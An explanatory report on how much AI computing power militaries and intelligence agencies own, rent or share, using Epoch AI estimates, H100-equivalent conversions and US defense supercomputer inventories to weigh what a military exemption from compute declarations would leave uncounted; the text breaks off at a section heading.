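# How much AI compute militaries and intelligence agencies control

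## What counts as military AI compute, and what an exemption would leave out

Military AI compute is the computing power that armed forces, defense ministries, intelligence agencies and nuclear weapons laboratories can use to train and run artificial intelligence. It consists of specialized chips, housed by the thousand in large buildings that can draw as much electricity as a town. Its physical size makes it easier to count than software or expertise, and several proposals for governing AI rely on this. They would require anyone who runs a large cluster of AI chips to declare its location, size and owner to a national regulator or an international body. States may ask to leave out their military and intelligence clusters, which raises the question of how much computing power would then go undeclared.

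*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) shows that as recently as 2019, the most powerful publicly known AI machine was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which belonged to the US government but not to its military. By March 2025, it was Colossus, a private machine that Elon Musk's company xAI had built in Memphis. Governments can still buy large machines, but they can also rent them or have a company run them at a secure site. Much of the difficulty in counting government compute comes from telling these arrangements apart.

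### Chips, clusters and the H100-equivalent

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for multiplying large tables of numbers, which is most of what training or running an AI model involves. Nvidia's data-center GPUs and Google's TPUs are familiar examples. A cluster is a set of accelerators networked so that they can work on one task. Epoch AI is a nonprofit institute that keeps public databases of AI chips and the buildings that house them. It counts buildings less than about 10 km apart as one data center if they share an owner or operator, whether or not the buildings are networked together. A data center's total is therefore an upper limit on the size of any cluster inside it.

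The number of chips is a poor measure of compute, because a new chip can do many times the work of an old one. Analysts therefore convert chCounts into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after an Nvidia chip widely used for AI training in 2024. They take a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second, divide it by the H100's figure of about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup>, and multiply by the number of chips. (An 8-bit number is stored in eight binary digits, which makes it imprecise, but AI models tolerate this and chips handle such numbers very fast.) Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e.

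Estimates of computing power can easily be wrong by a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Methodology* points out that Nvidia's data sheets normally list double the speed that applies to most work, because they assume a shortcut called sparsity that lets the chip skip part of the arithmetic. Chip names can cause an error of the same size. A GB200 is a package of two GPUs, but people in the industry who write of 50,000 "GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 single GPUs. For a military machine, one loosely worded announcement may be the only evidence, which would leave the estimate uncertain by a factor of two.

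Even a correct H100e figure measures only peak speed. In practice, chips do less work than that because they wait for data from memory and from each other, some break, and some sit idle between jobs. Pilz and colleagues caution that theoretical performance does not necessarily reflect how useful chips are for large-scale training. For example, ten thousand H100s on a slow network count the same as ten thousand on a fast one, but they are not much good for training a large model.

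The unit also doesn't measure other kinds of arithmetic, which makes the nuclear weapons laboratories a special case. Simulating an explosion or the flow of a gas usually requires 64-bit numbers, which are far more precise than AI needs. Some chips are strong at both kinds of work. Wccftech, a hardware news site, lists AMD's MI300A at 61.3 trillion 64-bit operations per second, against about 34 trillion for the H100. Nvidia, however, has been reducing 64-bit performance. The B100's peak 64-bit speed was about 10 percent lower than the previous generation's on the chip's general-purpose units and 55 percent lower on its matrix units, according to The Next Platform's *Sizing Up Compute Engines For HPC Work At 64-Bit Precision*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* (2025) reports that Nvidia gave up 64-bit performance in the later B300 to raise 4-bit speed by up to 50 percent.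 Lockwood writes in technical notes that the B300 has "essentially no FP64 performance" (FP64 is the 64-bit format).

So the H100e figure for a laboratory's simulation machine measures what the machine could do if its owner used it for AI, which may never happen. The reverse case is more useful to a regulator, because a cluster of B300s would be very poor at 64-bit physics, so a state that claimed an exemption for one as a simulation machine would not be very convincing.

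### Owned, reserved and shared compute

A supercomputer that a nuclear weapons laboratory buys and installs in its own machine hall is owned compute. Compute is reserved when a cloud company owns the accelerators but houses them in a facility that is cut off from the public internet, approved for secret data and open only to government agencies. Compute is shared when, for example, an army logistics office runs a language model in an ordinary commercial data center, on the same machines that serve banks and game studios.

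Public statistics do not follow these distinctions, and the Epoch AI tables described here have no category for military compute. Epoch's ownership data counts rented capacity under the cloud company, so reserved and shared compute is included in the totals for firms such as Amazon and Microsoft. Owned compute falls into a residual category called "Other", which also includes the US national laboratories. Epoch puts all chips sold to companies based in China into a single category, which it says does not imply government ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers chip use, but only by five leading AI developers, none of them a government.

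The amount of compute an exemption would remove can vary greatly depending on which of the three kinds it covers. In a hypothetical country, the armed forces own 20,000 H100e, a cloud company holds another 30,000 in classified facilities, and the defense ministry rents 50,000 of the one million H100e at a commercial site.

- An exemption for compute that the state owns removes 20,000 H100e from the declarations.
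- If it also covers facilities set aside for classified work, it removes 50,000.
- If it covers all military use, wherever that happens, it removes 100,000.
- If any military use frees the whole site from declaration, it removes 1,050,000.

The figure grows more than fiftyfold from the first line to the last, though the country's armed forces are the same throughout. The jump at the end comes entirely from counting shared compute, in large data centers where the military uses only a small part of the capacity. Shared compute is also the hardest kind to measure, because a user's share can change from week to week and, as Epoch AI notes, even companies' arrangements for a given data center are often secret.

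### From dollars and megawatts to H100e

Governments rarely publish chip counts for sensitive machines. Budgets and power supplies are more likely to be public, so estimates depend heavily on the rates used to convert spending and power into chip counts.

Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power (the power its computing hardware can draw), including chips, servers, networks, building, land and substations. Servers and networks account for $26 billion of this, and everything around them for the other $12 billion. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) provides the clearest example, xAI's second Memphis site, with an estimated 1,112,000 H100e on 946 megawatts for $35.8 billion. That works out to about $32,000 per H100e and 1,175 H100e per megawatt. The same calculations for three other sites, using figures from Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) and *AI data centers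 updates*, show how much these rates vary.

| Site (estimate of 2026) | H100e | IT power | Capital cost | H100e per MW | Cost per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | $35.8bn | 1,175 | $32,000 |
| Meta Aiken, South Carolina | 147,000 | 129 MW | $4.9bn | 1,140 | $33,000 |
| Google Omaha, Nebraska | 199,000 | 237 MW | $9.0bn | 840 | $45,000 |
| Envision Galaxy Ulanqab, China | 48,000 | 118 MW | $4.5bn | 407 | $94,000 |

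The last column reflects differences in the chips' efficiency, not in actual prices. Epoch applies the same cost per watt to every site, whatever its chips or country, so a site's cost per H100e is high exactly when its chips do little arithmetic per watt. The Chinese figure is weak evidence of a price in dollars, though it probably does reflect that money and power yield less AI arithmetic there.

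Outside estimates bracket the American figures. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), a news item from Investing.com, reports that the broker Bernstein arrived at $35 billion per gigawatt while Nvidia itself had spoken of $50–60 billion. If both meant IT power, then at Colossus 2's density they come to about $30,000 and $43,000–51,000 per H100e. (The $44 billion in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) looks like a rival estimate but mostly reflects a different unit: it is per gigawatt of *server* power, and IT power runs about 14 percent higher.) A fair working range is $30,000 to $50,000 per H100e:

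$1 billion ÷ $50,000 = 20,000 H100e, and $1 billion ÷ $30,000 ≈ 33,000 H100e.

That formula needs adjusting for some military budgets. A ministry that already has a hall and a power supply pays only for the servers and network, so at Colossus 2's rate a billion dollars buys it about 45,000 H100e. Laboratories may also pay less than companies do. Pilz and colleagues cite trade reporting that Oak Ridge got close to half off the GPUs in Summit. However, they also find that published contract values sometimes include years of operating costs, which buy no chips. For rented chips, Epoch AI used a price of $1.90 to $2.20 per H100 per hour when it estimated the cost of a 2025 training run. A ministry renting at that price could get 52,000 to 60,000 H100s for a year with a billion dollars, but would have none of them left to declare afterward.

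For megawatts, the largest American sites run from about 790 H100e per megawatt of IT power, at Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, to about 1,240 at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, going by Epoch AI's totals for each. Rounded, the working line is:

100 MW of IT power × 800 to 1,200 H100e per MW = 80,000 to 120,000 H100e.

The Ulanqab site would provide 41,000 with the same power. Older American machines fall in between. In March 2025, for example, the first Colossus had 200,000 H100-generation chips on about 300 megawatts, including cooling, or about 670 chips per megawatt.

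The compute estimate depends on whether the reported power figure includes cooling. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) takes a facility's total power to be about 1.2 times its IT power for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 times for others. If the 100 megawatts is what the grid connection can deliver to the whole building, the estimate falls to between 57,000 and 100,000 H100e.

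Megawatts are a useful measure because outsiders can estimate them without anyone's permission. Epoch AI's analysts count chillers and fans in satellite pictures, and they reckon that about 80 percent of their IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. This method could miss reserved compute because Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet Epoch AI says it can house tens of thousands of the company's own Trainium chips. Satellite pictures of a commercial site also don't show which customers are using the machines.

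### A line for frontier-scale clusters

Some clusters matter more than others, because only a large one can train a model at the frontier, meaning one that rivals the most capable models of its day. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Suppose a state wanted to repeat it on 100,000 H100e. Each H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on 16-bit numbers, half its 8-bit speed. If the cluster achieves 40 percent of its peak, which is an assumption, the run takes

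5 × 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4) = 1.25 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 145 days.

Five months is long for a training run but feasible. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, which would be a shorter run of 102 days on 100,000 chips, though it stresses that xAI's public statements are vague and the uncertainty is large. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, which Epoch believes most frontier developers now do, would cut the 145 days to about 73 if the cluster maintained the same 40 percent utilization. So 100,000 H100e is, if anything, a high estimate. At the conversion rates above, a cluster of that size costs $3–5 billion and needs 80 to 125 megawatts of IT power.

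From here on, "frontier-scale" means 100,000 H100e or more. This threshold is our choice, as no treaty or regulator has set it. Smaller clusters can do the same run more slowly. It takes 290 days with 50,000 H100e and about two years with 20,000, so a patient government could work below the threshold.

It also has to move every year, because the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. A training run five times the size of Grok 4's would occupy 100,000 H100e for two years, or 500,000 for five months. In September 2024 the largest AI data center in the world had 100,000 H100e, by Epoch AI's count, and the record has since doubled every seven months. Colossus 2, now the largest, is more than ten times that size. AI companies often don't publish their training figures, but models released in 2026 have very likely passed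 Grok 4's. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asked forecasters whether anyone would train a model with 10<sup>27</sup> operations, twice Grok 4's total, before June 2027.

A cluster that has fallen behind the frontier can still do large training runs. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that the leading site of December 2025, with roughly 370,000 H100e, could repeat the training of GPT-4, the best-known model of 2023, more than 20 times a month. At the same rate per H100e, a cluster at the 100,000 H100e threshold could do so about five times a month.

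### Share, number and capability

The amount of compute an exemption would leave out can be measured as a share of the world stock (all AI chips sold to date), as a number of clusters, or by whether a single exempt cluster could train a frontier model. People often switch between these measures, even though they can lead to opposite conclusions.

If a country's whole exempt holding were one cluster of 100,000 H100e, leaving it out would miss 0.6 percent of the world stock, which Epoch AI puts at about 16 million H100e in the third quarter of 2025. That share is well within the error of the world estimate. Yet the cluster could repeat the largest known training run of 2025 without anyone outside having been told that it existed.

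If 400,000 H100e were instead spread over 80 bases, with 5,000 at each, the missing share would be four times larger and there would be 80 missing clusters, but any one of them would need about eight years for the same run. Together, they could finish it sooner. Pilz and colleagues expect that companies short of power at one site may increasingly split training runs across several. An armed force could try the same, but it would need fast links between the bases and software to synchronize all 80 sites.

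Which meaning matters depends on what the declarations are for. An agency tracking the growth of the world's computing power can tolerate a missing 0.6 percent. Inspectors need to know the number of sites so they can plan their visits. But if states had promised not to train models above a certain size, the share would hardly matter, because one large enough undeclared cluster is sufficient to break the promise. The most sensitive part of such an agreement would be its treatment of shared compute. A commercial site as large as Colossus 2 could in principle finish a training run of Grok 4's size in about 13 days. If a single defense contract exempted the whole site from declaration, the exemption would cover far more training capacity than the armed forces themselves had ever bought.

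## How much AI compute exists and which companies own it

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e of AI accelerators by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). This is the best public figure for the world stock, but it includes chips that were not yet running. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that about three months passed between delivery of its hardware and the first income from it. If the typical delay is one quarter, about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025; if it is two quarters, about 12 million were. A running cluster of 100,000 H100e would therefore be 0.5 percent of all compute sold, or 0.8 percent of running compute if the delay is two quarters.

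### How Epoch AI arrives at the total

Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates their number mostly from chipmakers' revenue. It divides a company's quarterly revenue from each type of chip by that chip's average price. To use invented round numbers, $30 billion of revenue at $30,000 a chip means a million chips, and if each does 2.5 times the work of an H100, that makes 2.5 million H100e. Prices come from company statements, press reports and financial analysts, and these sources don't always agree. Epoch AI therefore runs many simulations, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from plausible ranges each time. The median result is the estimate, and the middle 90 percent of results form the error range, which spans about a factor of two for most types of chip. Epoch AI is least confident in its figures for Amazon's Trainium chips and most confident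 in those for Nvidia, because Nvidia has disclosed some of its shipments.

This method is useful for studying military compute because it doesn't require knowing where the chips went. Nvidia books the same revenue whether a server goes to a public cloud or an air base, so the total includes secret machines even if outsiders can't locate them. However, Epoch AI tracks only five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), so the total would miss a chip that an intelligence agency designed for itself. The records also begin only in 2022 for Nvidia and in 2024 for AMD, which leaves out older government machines such as Summit, with its 27,648 Nvidia chips. That omission matters little because the last two years of sales make up most of the stock.

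The total has grown a lot since the end of 2025. Epoch AI's Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's 8-bit computing capacity had risen 2.6-fold in a year. A report on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), specifies that the comparison runs from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026 and covers all chips sold to date. Buyers had taken about 12 million H100e by the earlier date, so the later total is

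12 million × 2.6 ≈ 31 million H100e.

In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 came to about 4 million H100e. At that growth rate, the next two quarters would add 5 million and 6.3 million, which also brings the total to 31 million. This agreement is only slightly reassuring, because both growth rates come from the same sales data.

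Epoch AI thinks the world's stock of AI compute will probably double or triple during 2026, which would bring it to 40 to 60 million H100e by December. A military cluster that stayed at 100,000 H100e would then fall from 0.5 percent of the world stock at the end of 2025 to around 0.2 percent a year later.

An agency's share of the world's compute falls further if it is measured by capacity for inference, the running of finished models. Li's 4.6-fold figure is for inference on long tasks that a model works through step by step. These tasks depend heavily on a chip's memory and its links to other chips, and both have improved far more than peak arithmetic in Nvidia's newest products. By Epoch AI's model, one GB300 can do eight times as much of this work as an H200, a chip from the previous generation. An agency that bought nothing between the two dates would have seen its share of the world's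 peak compute fall to 38 percent of its earlier level, and its share of inference capacity to 22 percent. The inference index is still rather theoretical. When Epoch AI checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 produced about half the predicted output.

### Five companies with 71 percent

Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. If the world total is 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e), their share is about 14.2 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google first with around 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of those are TPUs, which Google designs for itself. Meta had about 2.3 million, which leaves roughly 6.9 million for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle combined.

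Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are easy to attribute to an owner, because neither company seems to have sold any until the end of 2025. But Anthropic has now ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs to own itself, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may end up with 10 to 20 percent of Google's 2026 production.

Nvidia's chips are harder to trace to their owners because Nvidia doesn't publish a list of customers. It occasionally reports what share of its data-center revenue comes from its biggest customers. For most of 2025 that share was about half, and the group apparently included Oracle but not Meta. Epoch AI uses outside analysts' estimates to divide that half among the companies. Bloomberg's analysts, for example, attributed 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft in early 2025. Data centers brought in about 88 percent of Nvidia's revenue, so Microsoft accounted for about 21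 percent of data-center revenue.

Epoch AI then checks the split against what the companies spend. On the analysts' figure of 11 percent of Nvidia's data-center sales, Meta would have put a shrinking part of its capital budget into Nvidia chips in 2025, just when it was pouring money into AI. That seemed wrong, and Epoch AI raised the figure to about 13 percent. There is also a small correction for bulk discounts. If a hyperscaler pays a fraction *d* less than other buyers, and hyperscalers make up a fraction *h* of the market, each of its dollars buys

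(1 − *hd*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

times as many chips as the average dollar. With *h* at one half and discounts of 5 to 10 percent, that comes to 3 to 6 percent more chips.

The combined share is better supported than the split among the five companies, because Nvidia reports something close to it directly, while the split relies on analysts' estimates that mostly date from 2024 or early 2025. Still, Epoch AI's earlier reading of the same database put the combined share at about two-thirds, up from roughly 60 percent. The difference of four percentage points between that reading and the current one equals 800,000 H100e, or eight frontier-scale clusters, and comes from better accounting, not chip purchases.

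These companies are also spending faster on AI compute than any government. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that hyperscalers' capital spending was $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and, if the trend holds, will reach $770 billion for the year and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Some of that money goes to other things, such as Amazon's warehouses, but a defense ministry that spent $1 billion on an AI cluster would still match only about 14 hours of the hyperscalers' first-quarter spending.

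Epoch AI counts rented chips under their owners, so the 71 percent should already include the classified cloud, but the classified cloud is far too small to stand out in that total. A classified facility with 50,000 H100e would be 0.7 percent of what Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle hold together. The estimate for Google's TPUs alone ranges from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e, a difference 28 times the size of that facility. The ownership figures therefore can't be used to work out how much reserved compute exists, even with a better estimate of chip sales.

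### The "Other" category

Compute owned by militaries and intelligence agencies outside China should be in the remainder that Epoch AI calls "Other". Epoch AI doesn't publish a breakdown of this remainder, but part of one can be worked out by subtraction, using its other estimates.

| Owner, end of 2025 | H100e | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million | 25% |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 11.5% |
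| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together | 6.9 million | 34.5% |
| Companies in China, without smuggled chips | 1.1 million | 5.5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 3% |
| Tesla (September 2025) | 0.12 million | 0.6% |
| Everyone else | 3.2 million | 16% |

Estimates of Nvidia's sales support the last line. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts those sales at over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that roughly a quarter of Nvidia's compute, or about 3.3 million H100e, belongs to owners it can't name. If the hyperscalers own two-thirds, the figure given earlier, the remainder would be closer to 4 million.

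Most of this compute isn't military. Epoch AI thinks neoclouds, newer and smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, may own most of it. The largest neocloud, CoreWeave, has cited an outside estimate that it was bigger than the next 15 in the United States and Europe combined. That would put those 15 at no more than about 0.85 million H100e in total.

Nvidia uses "sovereign AI" as a marketing term for projects that a government outside the United States champions and a company usually owns. It names Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK as the main locations. Sovereign AI made up 15 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025. Nvidia sold around 8 million H100e that year (Epoch AI puts 2025 sales at almost three times those of 2024, when Nvidia sold about 2.7 million chips of the H100's generation), so the sovereign part was something like 1.2 million. A defense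 ministry might well rent capacity from such a project, but it would do so as a customer of a cloud company.

Excluding both the 15 neoclouds and the sovereign projects leaves about 1.1 million H100e, or more if the two groups overlap, as they probably do. This remainder is spread across dozens of small cloud companies, businesses that own their machines and research laboratories, and it must also include the smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia hardware reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of US export controls, mostly through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies. It assumes that Nvidia's biggest customers didn't divert these chips, so they must be counted under "everyone else" in the last line of the table. Moving them to China would cut "everyone else" to between 1.6 and 2.9 million H100e and raise the Chinese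 share of the world stock from just over 5 percent to between 7 and 13 percent. The share of the Chinese total that serves the armed forces has to be estimated separately.

AMD's MI300A, which is meant mainly for scientific computing at places such as the US national laboratories, is the closest thing to a military category in these accounts. Epoch AI assigns every MI300A to "Other", so any that a nuclear weapons laboratory bought are in a known part of that category. But if an army bought ordinary Nvidia servers through a distributor, the accounts would not distinguish it from an insurance company. The 3.2 million is therefore a very loose upper limit on what all armed forces outside China could have bought for themselves since the records began.

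### What the public share can and cannot show

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al.) catalogs about 500 systems that operated or were planned between 2019 and early 2025 and sorts them by owner. Companies held 40 percent of the total performance in 2019 and 80 percent in 2025, while the public sector's share fell below 20 percent. Epoch AI calculates from the same dataset that the combined performance of public clusters grew 1.8-fold a year and that of private clusters grew 2.7-fold. If both rates had continued, a public share of 20 percent in March 2025 would have shrunk to about 12 percent by September 2026.

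"Public" covers both government and academia, so it includes university climate computers as well as those at weapons laboratories. The military share must be smaller than the public share, but the dataset's categories are too broad to show by how much. Some projects are labeled "Public/Private", including the giant campus planned in Abu Dhabi.

The more serious problem is that the list covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Pilz and colleagues believe the overall distribution is still broadly representative. There is reason to doubt this for the public share. They relied mainly on company announcements, on research papers about notable models and on the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers that owners enter voluntarily. Civil government laboratories like to appear in the Top500, and taxpayers usually get a press release. Cloud companies have much less reason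 to describe each cluster. If the list had caught half of all public capacity and only 15 percent of private capacity (the half is a guess, the 15 percent is close to the coverage that Pilz and colleagues estimate for the largest companies), the true public share would be

(20 ÷ 0.5) ÷ (20 ÷ 0.5 + 80 ÷ 0.15) ≈ 7 percent.

The list includes almost no truly secret systems, however well it covers open ones, because intelligence agencies don't enter their clusters in voluntary rankings. It also leaves out any machine with less than 1 percent of the leading machine's performance, a threshold of about 2,000 H100e in March 2025. That could exclude many small clusters on military bases.

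The world stock in March 2025 was about 9 million H100e, judging by Epoch AI's totals for the quarters on either side, so a hidden military cluster of 100,000 H100e would have added about one percentage point to the public share. Adding ten points would have taken 900,000 H100e, more than four times the size of Colossus. That much hardware would have cost $27–45 billion at $30,000 to $50,000 per H100e, and it would have drawn about 1.3 gigawatts at Colossus's efficiency. It's very unlikely that any government hid a purchase that large, but a single frontier-scale cluster could have been missing from the list without visibly changing the percentages.

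The national shares are also uncertain. Pilz and colleagues placed 15 percent of performance in China, about three times the share that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025 according to Epoch AI's data. Part of the gap arises because Epoch AI's figure is more recent and China's share has been falling. Smuggled chips could explain some of it, because a machine built from them can appear in a list of sites but not in official sales to China. The rest may come from uneven coverage.

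### The largest sites and their users

Colossus 2 has 1.1 million H100e, about 3.6 percent of all the AI compute sold worldwide by the middle of 2026. The next largest sites were about half that size when last estimated. The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had about 510,000 H100e in March 2026, and Amazon's campus in Indiana had about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, from about 700,000 Trainium2 chips.

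*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Epoch AI was tracking more than 60 large AI data centers, either running or under construction, with a total of about 12 million H100e. Three of the top 60 are in China. Liang also gives the 12 million as 27 percent of the world's deployed compute. That can't be right as stated, because it would mean 44 million H100e were deployed worldwide, far more than had been bought. The percentage may refer only to the compute already running. Whatever the explanation, most of the world's AI chips are outside the sites that Epoch AI watches by satellite.

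Declaring even a well-known site can be complicated because several companies may be involved. At Abilene, Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or co-own the site, Oracle is reportedly buying the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI assigns ownership without strict legal criteria, which is fine for research. A treaty that required countries to declare each site's owner, or that exempted government-owned compute, would have to define whether the owner is the company that owns the site, the one that owns the chips, or the one that uses them.

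The users are fewer than the owners. In its explorer of September 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much compute each of five leading developers had for research, training and inference at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100e, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
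| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Together they had about 6.1 million H100e, or 38 percent of the 16 million probably running at the time. The smallest had six times the compute of a frontier-scale cluster, though not all of it in one place.

The OpenAI figure is fairly reliable. Epoch AI converted the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI disclosed it was using into H100e, based on the mix of chips Nvidia had been selling. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion, was 1.64 million H100e, within 6 percent of the first. Anthropic's figure is less certain. It rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, and OpenAI has obvious reasons to slant its description of a rival. Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only 42 percent of OpenAI's, which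 suggests a smaller fleet, unless much of the growth came late in the year or its chips were cheaper.

None of these estimates lists government work separately, and the accounting differs by developer. Epoch AI's figure for Anthropic includes the chips that run its models in other companies' clouds, while the figure for OpenAI probably leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models. So if a defense agency uses an Anthropic model through Amazon, the compute is counted in Anthropic's total, but if it uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft, the compute is most likely counted only under Microsoft, which owns the chips.

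Large blocks of compute can also change users quickly. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100e) and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. A defense ministry with that much money could sign a similar contract, and the ownership figures would not change.

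## Machines owned by the US Defense Department and the nuclear weapons laboratories

Sales figures don't show how much compute the US military owns, so the only way to measure it is to count individual machines. The Defense Department's publicly known accelerators total just under 800 H100e, less than a thousandth of xAI's Colossus 2. The nuclear weapons laboratories, which belong to the Department of Energy, have a little over 50,000 H100e, about 44,000 of them in one machine in California.

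### The modernization program's inventory

Most of the Defense Department's known supercomputers belong to the High Performance Computing Modernization Program (HPCMP). Congress established the program in 1992 to provide computing for military laboratories and test facilities, according to GovCIO Media's *NPS Launches First New NVIDIA AI Supercomputer in US Military*. HPCMP's *Systems Summary* lists the number of nodes (individual servers) in each system and the number of accelerators in each node. Nautilus, a Navy machine, has 32 nodes with four Nvidia A100s each, for a total of 128, and 16 nodes with one graphics card each for visualizing results. Its other 1,432 compute nodes have no accelerators.

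Adding up all 18 systems, including ten that HPCMP still described as upcoming, gives 2,060 accelerators and more than two million ordinary processor cores.

| Accelerator | Number | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 96 | 1 | 96 |
| AMD MI300A | 128 | 1 | 128 |
| Nvidia A100 | 728 | 1/3 | 243 |
| Nvidia V100 | 372 | 1/14 | 27 |
| Others (small inference chips, graphics cards, AMD MI250X) | 736 | 1/10 | 74 |
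| Total | 2,060 | | about 570 |

The rates in the third column are rough. An A100 has about a third of the H100's peak 8-bit speed. The V100's rate is derived from a comparison by Pilz and colleagues, who found that Colossus, with 200,000 chips of the H100's generation, had over 50 times the 16-bit performance of Summit, with its 27,648 V100s. A V100 therefore has about a seventh of an H100's 16-bit performance. On the 8-bit measure it has about a fourteenth, because the H100 doubles its speed when it goes from 16 bits to 8 and the V100 doesn't. The one-tenth in the last row is a round guess for a mixed group. Errors in these rates would not change the conclusion much, because even if all 2,060 chips were as fast as an H100, the total would be only about 2,100 H100e.

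The inventory is also somewhat out of date. Four of the 18 systems are past their retirement dates. They hold 776 of the accelerators, but most of those are old and weak, and together they account for only about 70 H100e. The ten upcoming systems account for about 400 of the 570 H100e. HPCMP expected all ten by June 2025, so most are probably running, though its dates do slip. For example, in 2022 it bought two machines that it expected to be in service in 2023, but the inventory lists two machines with exactly the same core counts as those two, Ruth and Marlyn, as due in the summer of 2024.

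The accelerators also do not form a single training cluster. They are spread over several sites, and the largest group of modern ones is the 128 MI300As in a Navy machine called Blueback. Operating rules further limit how many a single job can use. HPCMP's *Unclassified Systems* lists a limit of 128 processor cores and 24 hours for each machine-learning job on Narwhal, another Navy system. A node has 128 cores, so a job can use only one node, with at most two V100s. The Navy could change these limits, which suit many researchers with small problems, but they suggest that nobody was training large models on Narwhal.

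### What 118 petaflops means

HPCMP said in its statement on the 2022 purchase that the new machines would bring its "aggregate supercomputing capability" to 118 petaflops. A petaflop is 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and supercomputer centers normally count operations on 64-bit numbers. The total is large for the simulations of airflow, armor and weather that the program exists to run.

To see how little it reveals about AI, suppose first that all 118 petaflops came from H100s. At about 34 trillion 64-bit operations per second each, that would take

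118 × 10<sup>15</sup> ÷ 34 × 10<sup>12</sup> ≈ 3,500 H100s.

Now suppose instead that they all came from ordinary processors. A processor that can split one 64-bit slot into eight 8-bit ones does about eight times as many operations at the lower precision, so 118 petaflops would become about 940, which is the 8-bit speed of some 470 H100s. The same headline figure is therefore compatible with AI capacities that differ by a factor of seven. (The H100e count leaves ordinary processors out. They can run AI models, but they are slow and a large training run on them would be impractical.)

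Petaflops are an even more misleading measure of AI capacity for individual machines. Carpenter, at the Army's engineering research center in Mississippi, has a peak of 17.65 petaflops, the highest of the six machines in *Unclassified Systems*, but its only accelerators are eight graphics cards for visualization. (The *Systems Summary* lists an earlier, smaller Carpenter, at 9.3 petaflops, with the same eight cards.) SCOUT, at the Army Research Laboratory, has a peak of only 1.2 petaflops but more AI capacity than Carpenter, because it has 648 accelerators, more than any other system in the inventory. Most of them are small inference chips that add little to a 64-bit total.

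HPCMP wrote that the systems it bought in 2022 included "significant capabilities for artificial intelligence". They added 10 petaflops, more than 185,000 processor cores and 64 AI accelerators.

This count leaves out the program's classified machines. The title *Unclassified Systems* implies that they exist, but HPCMP doesn't list them separately or give their chip counts. The 118 petaflops may include them. If they resemble the unclassified machines, with many processors and few accelerators, they would add a few hundred H100e. This is a guess, but one piece of evidence from outside the program supports it.

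### Small clusters in the commands and schools

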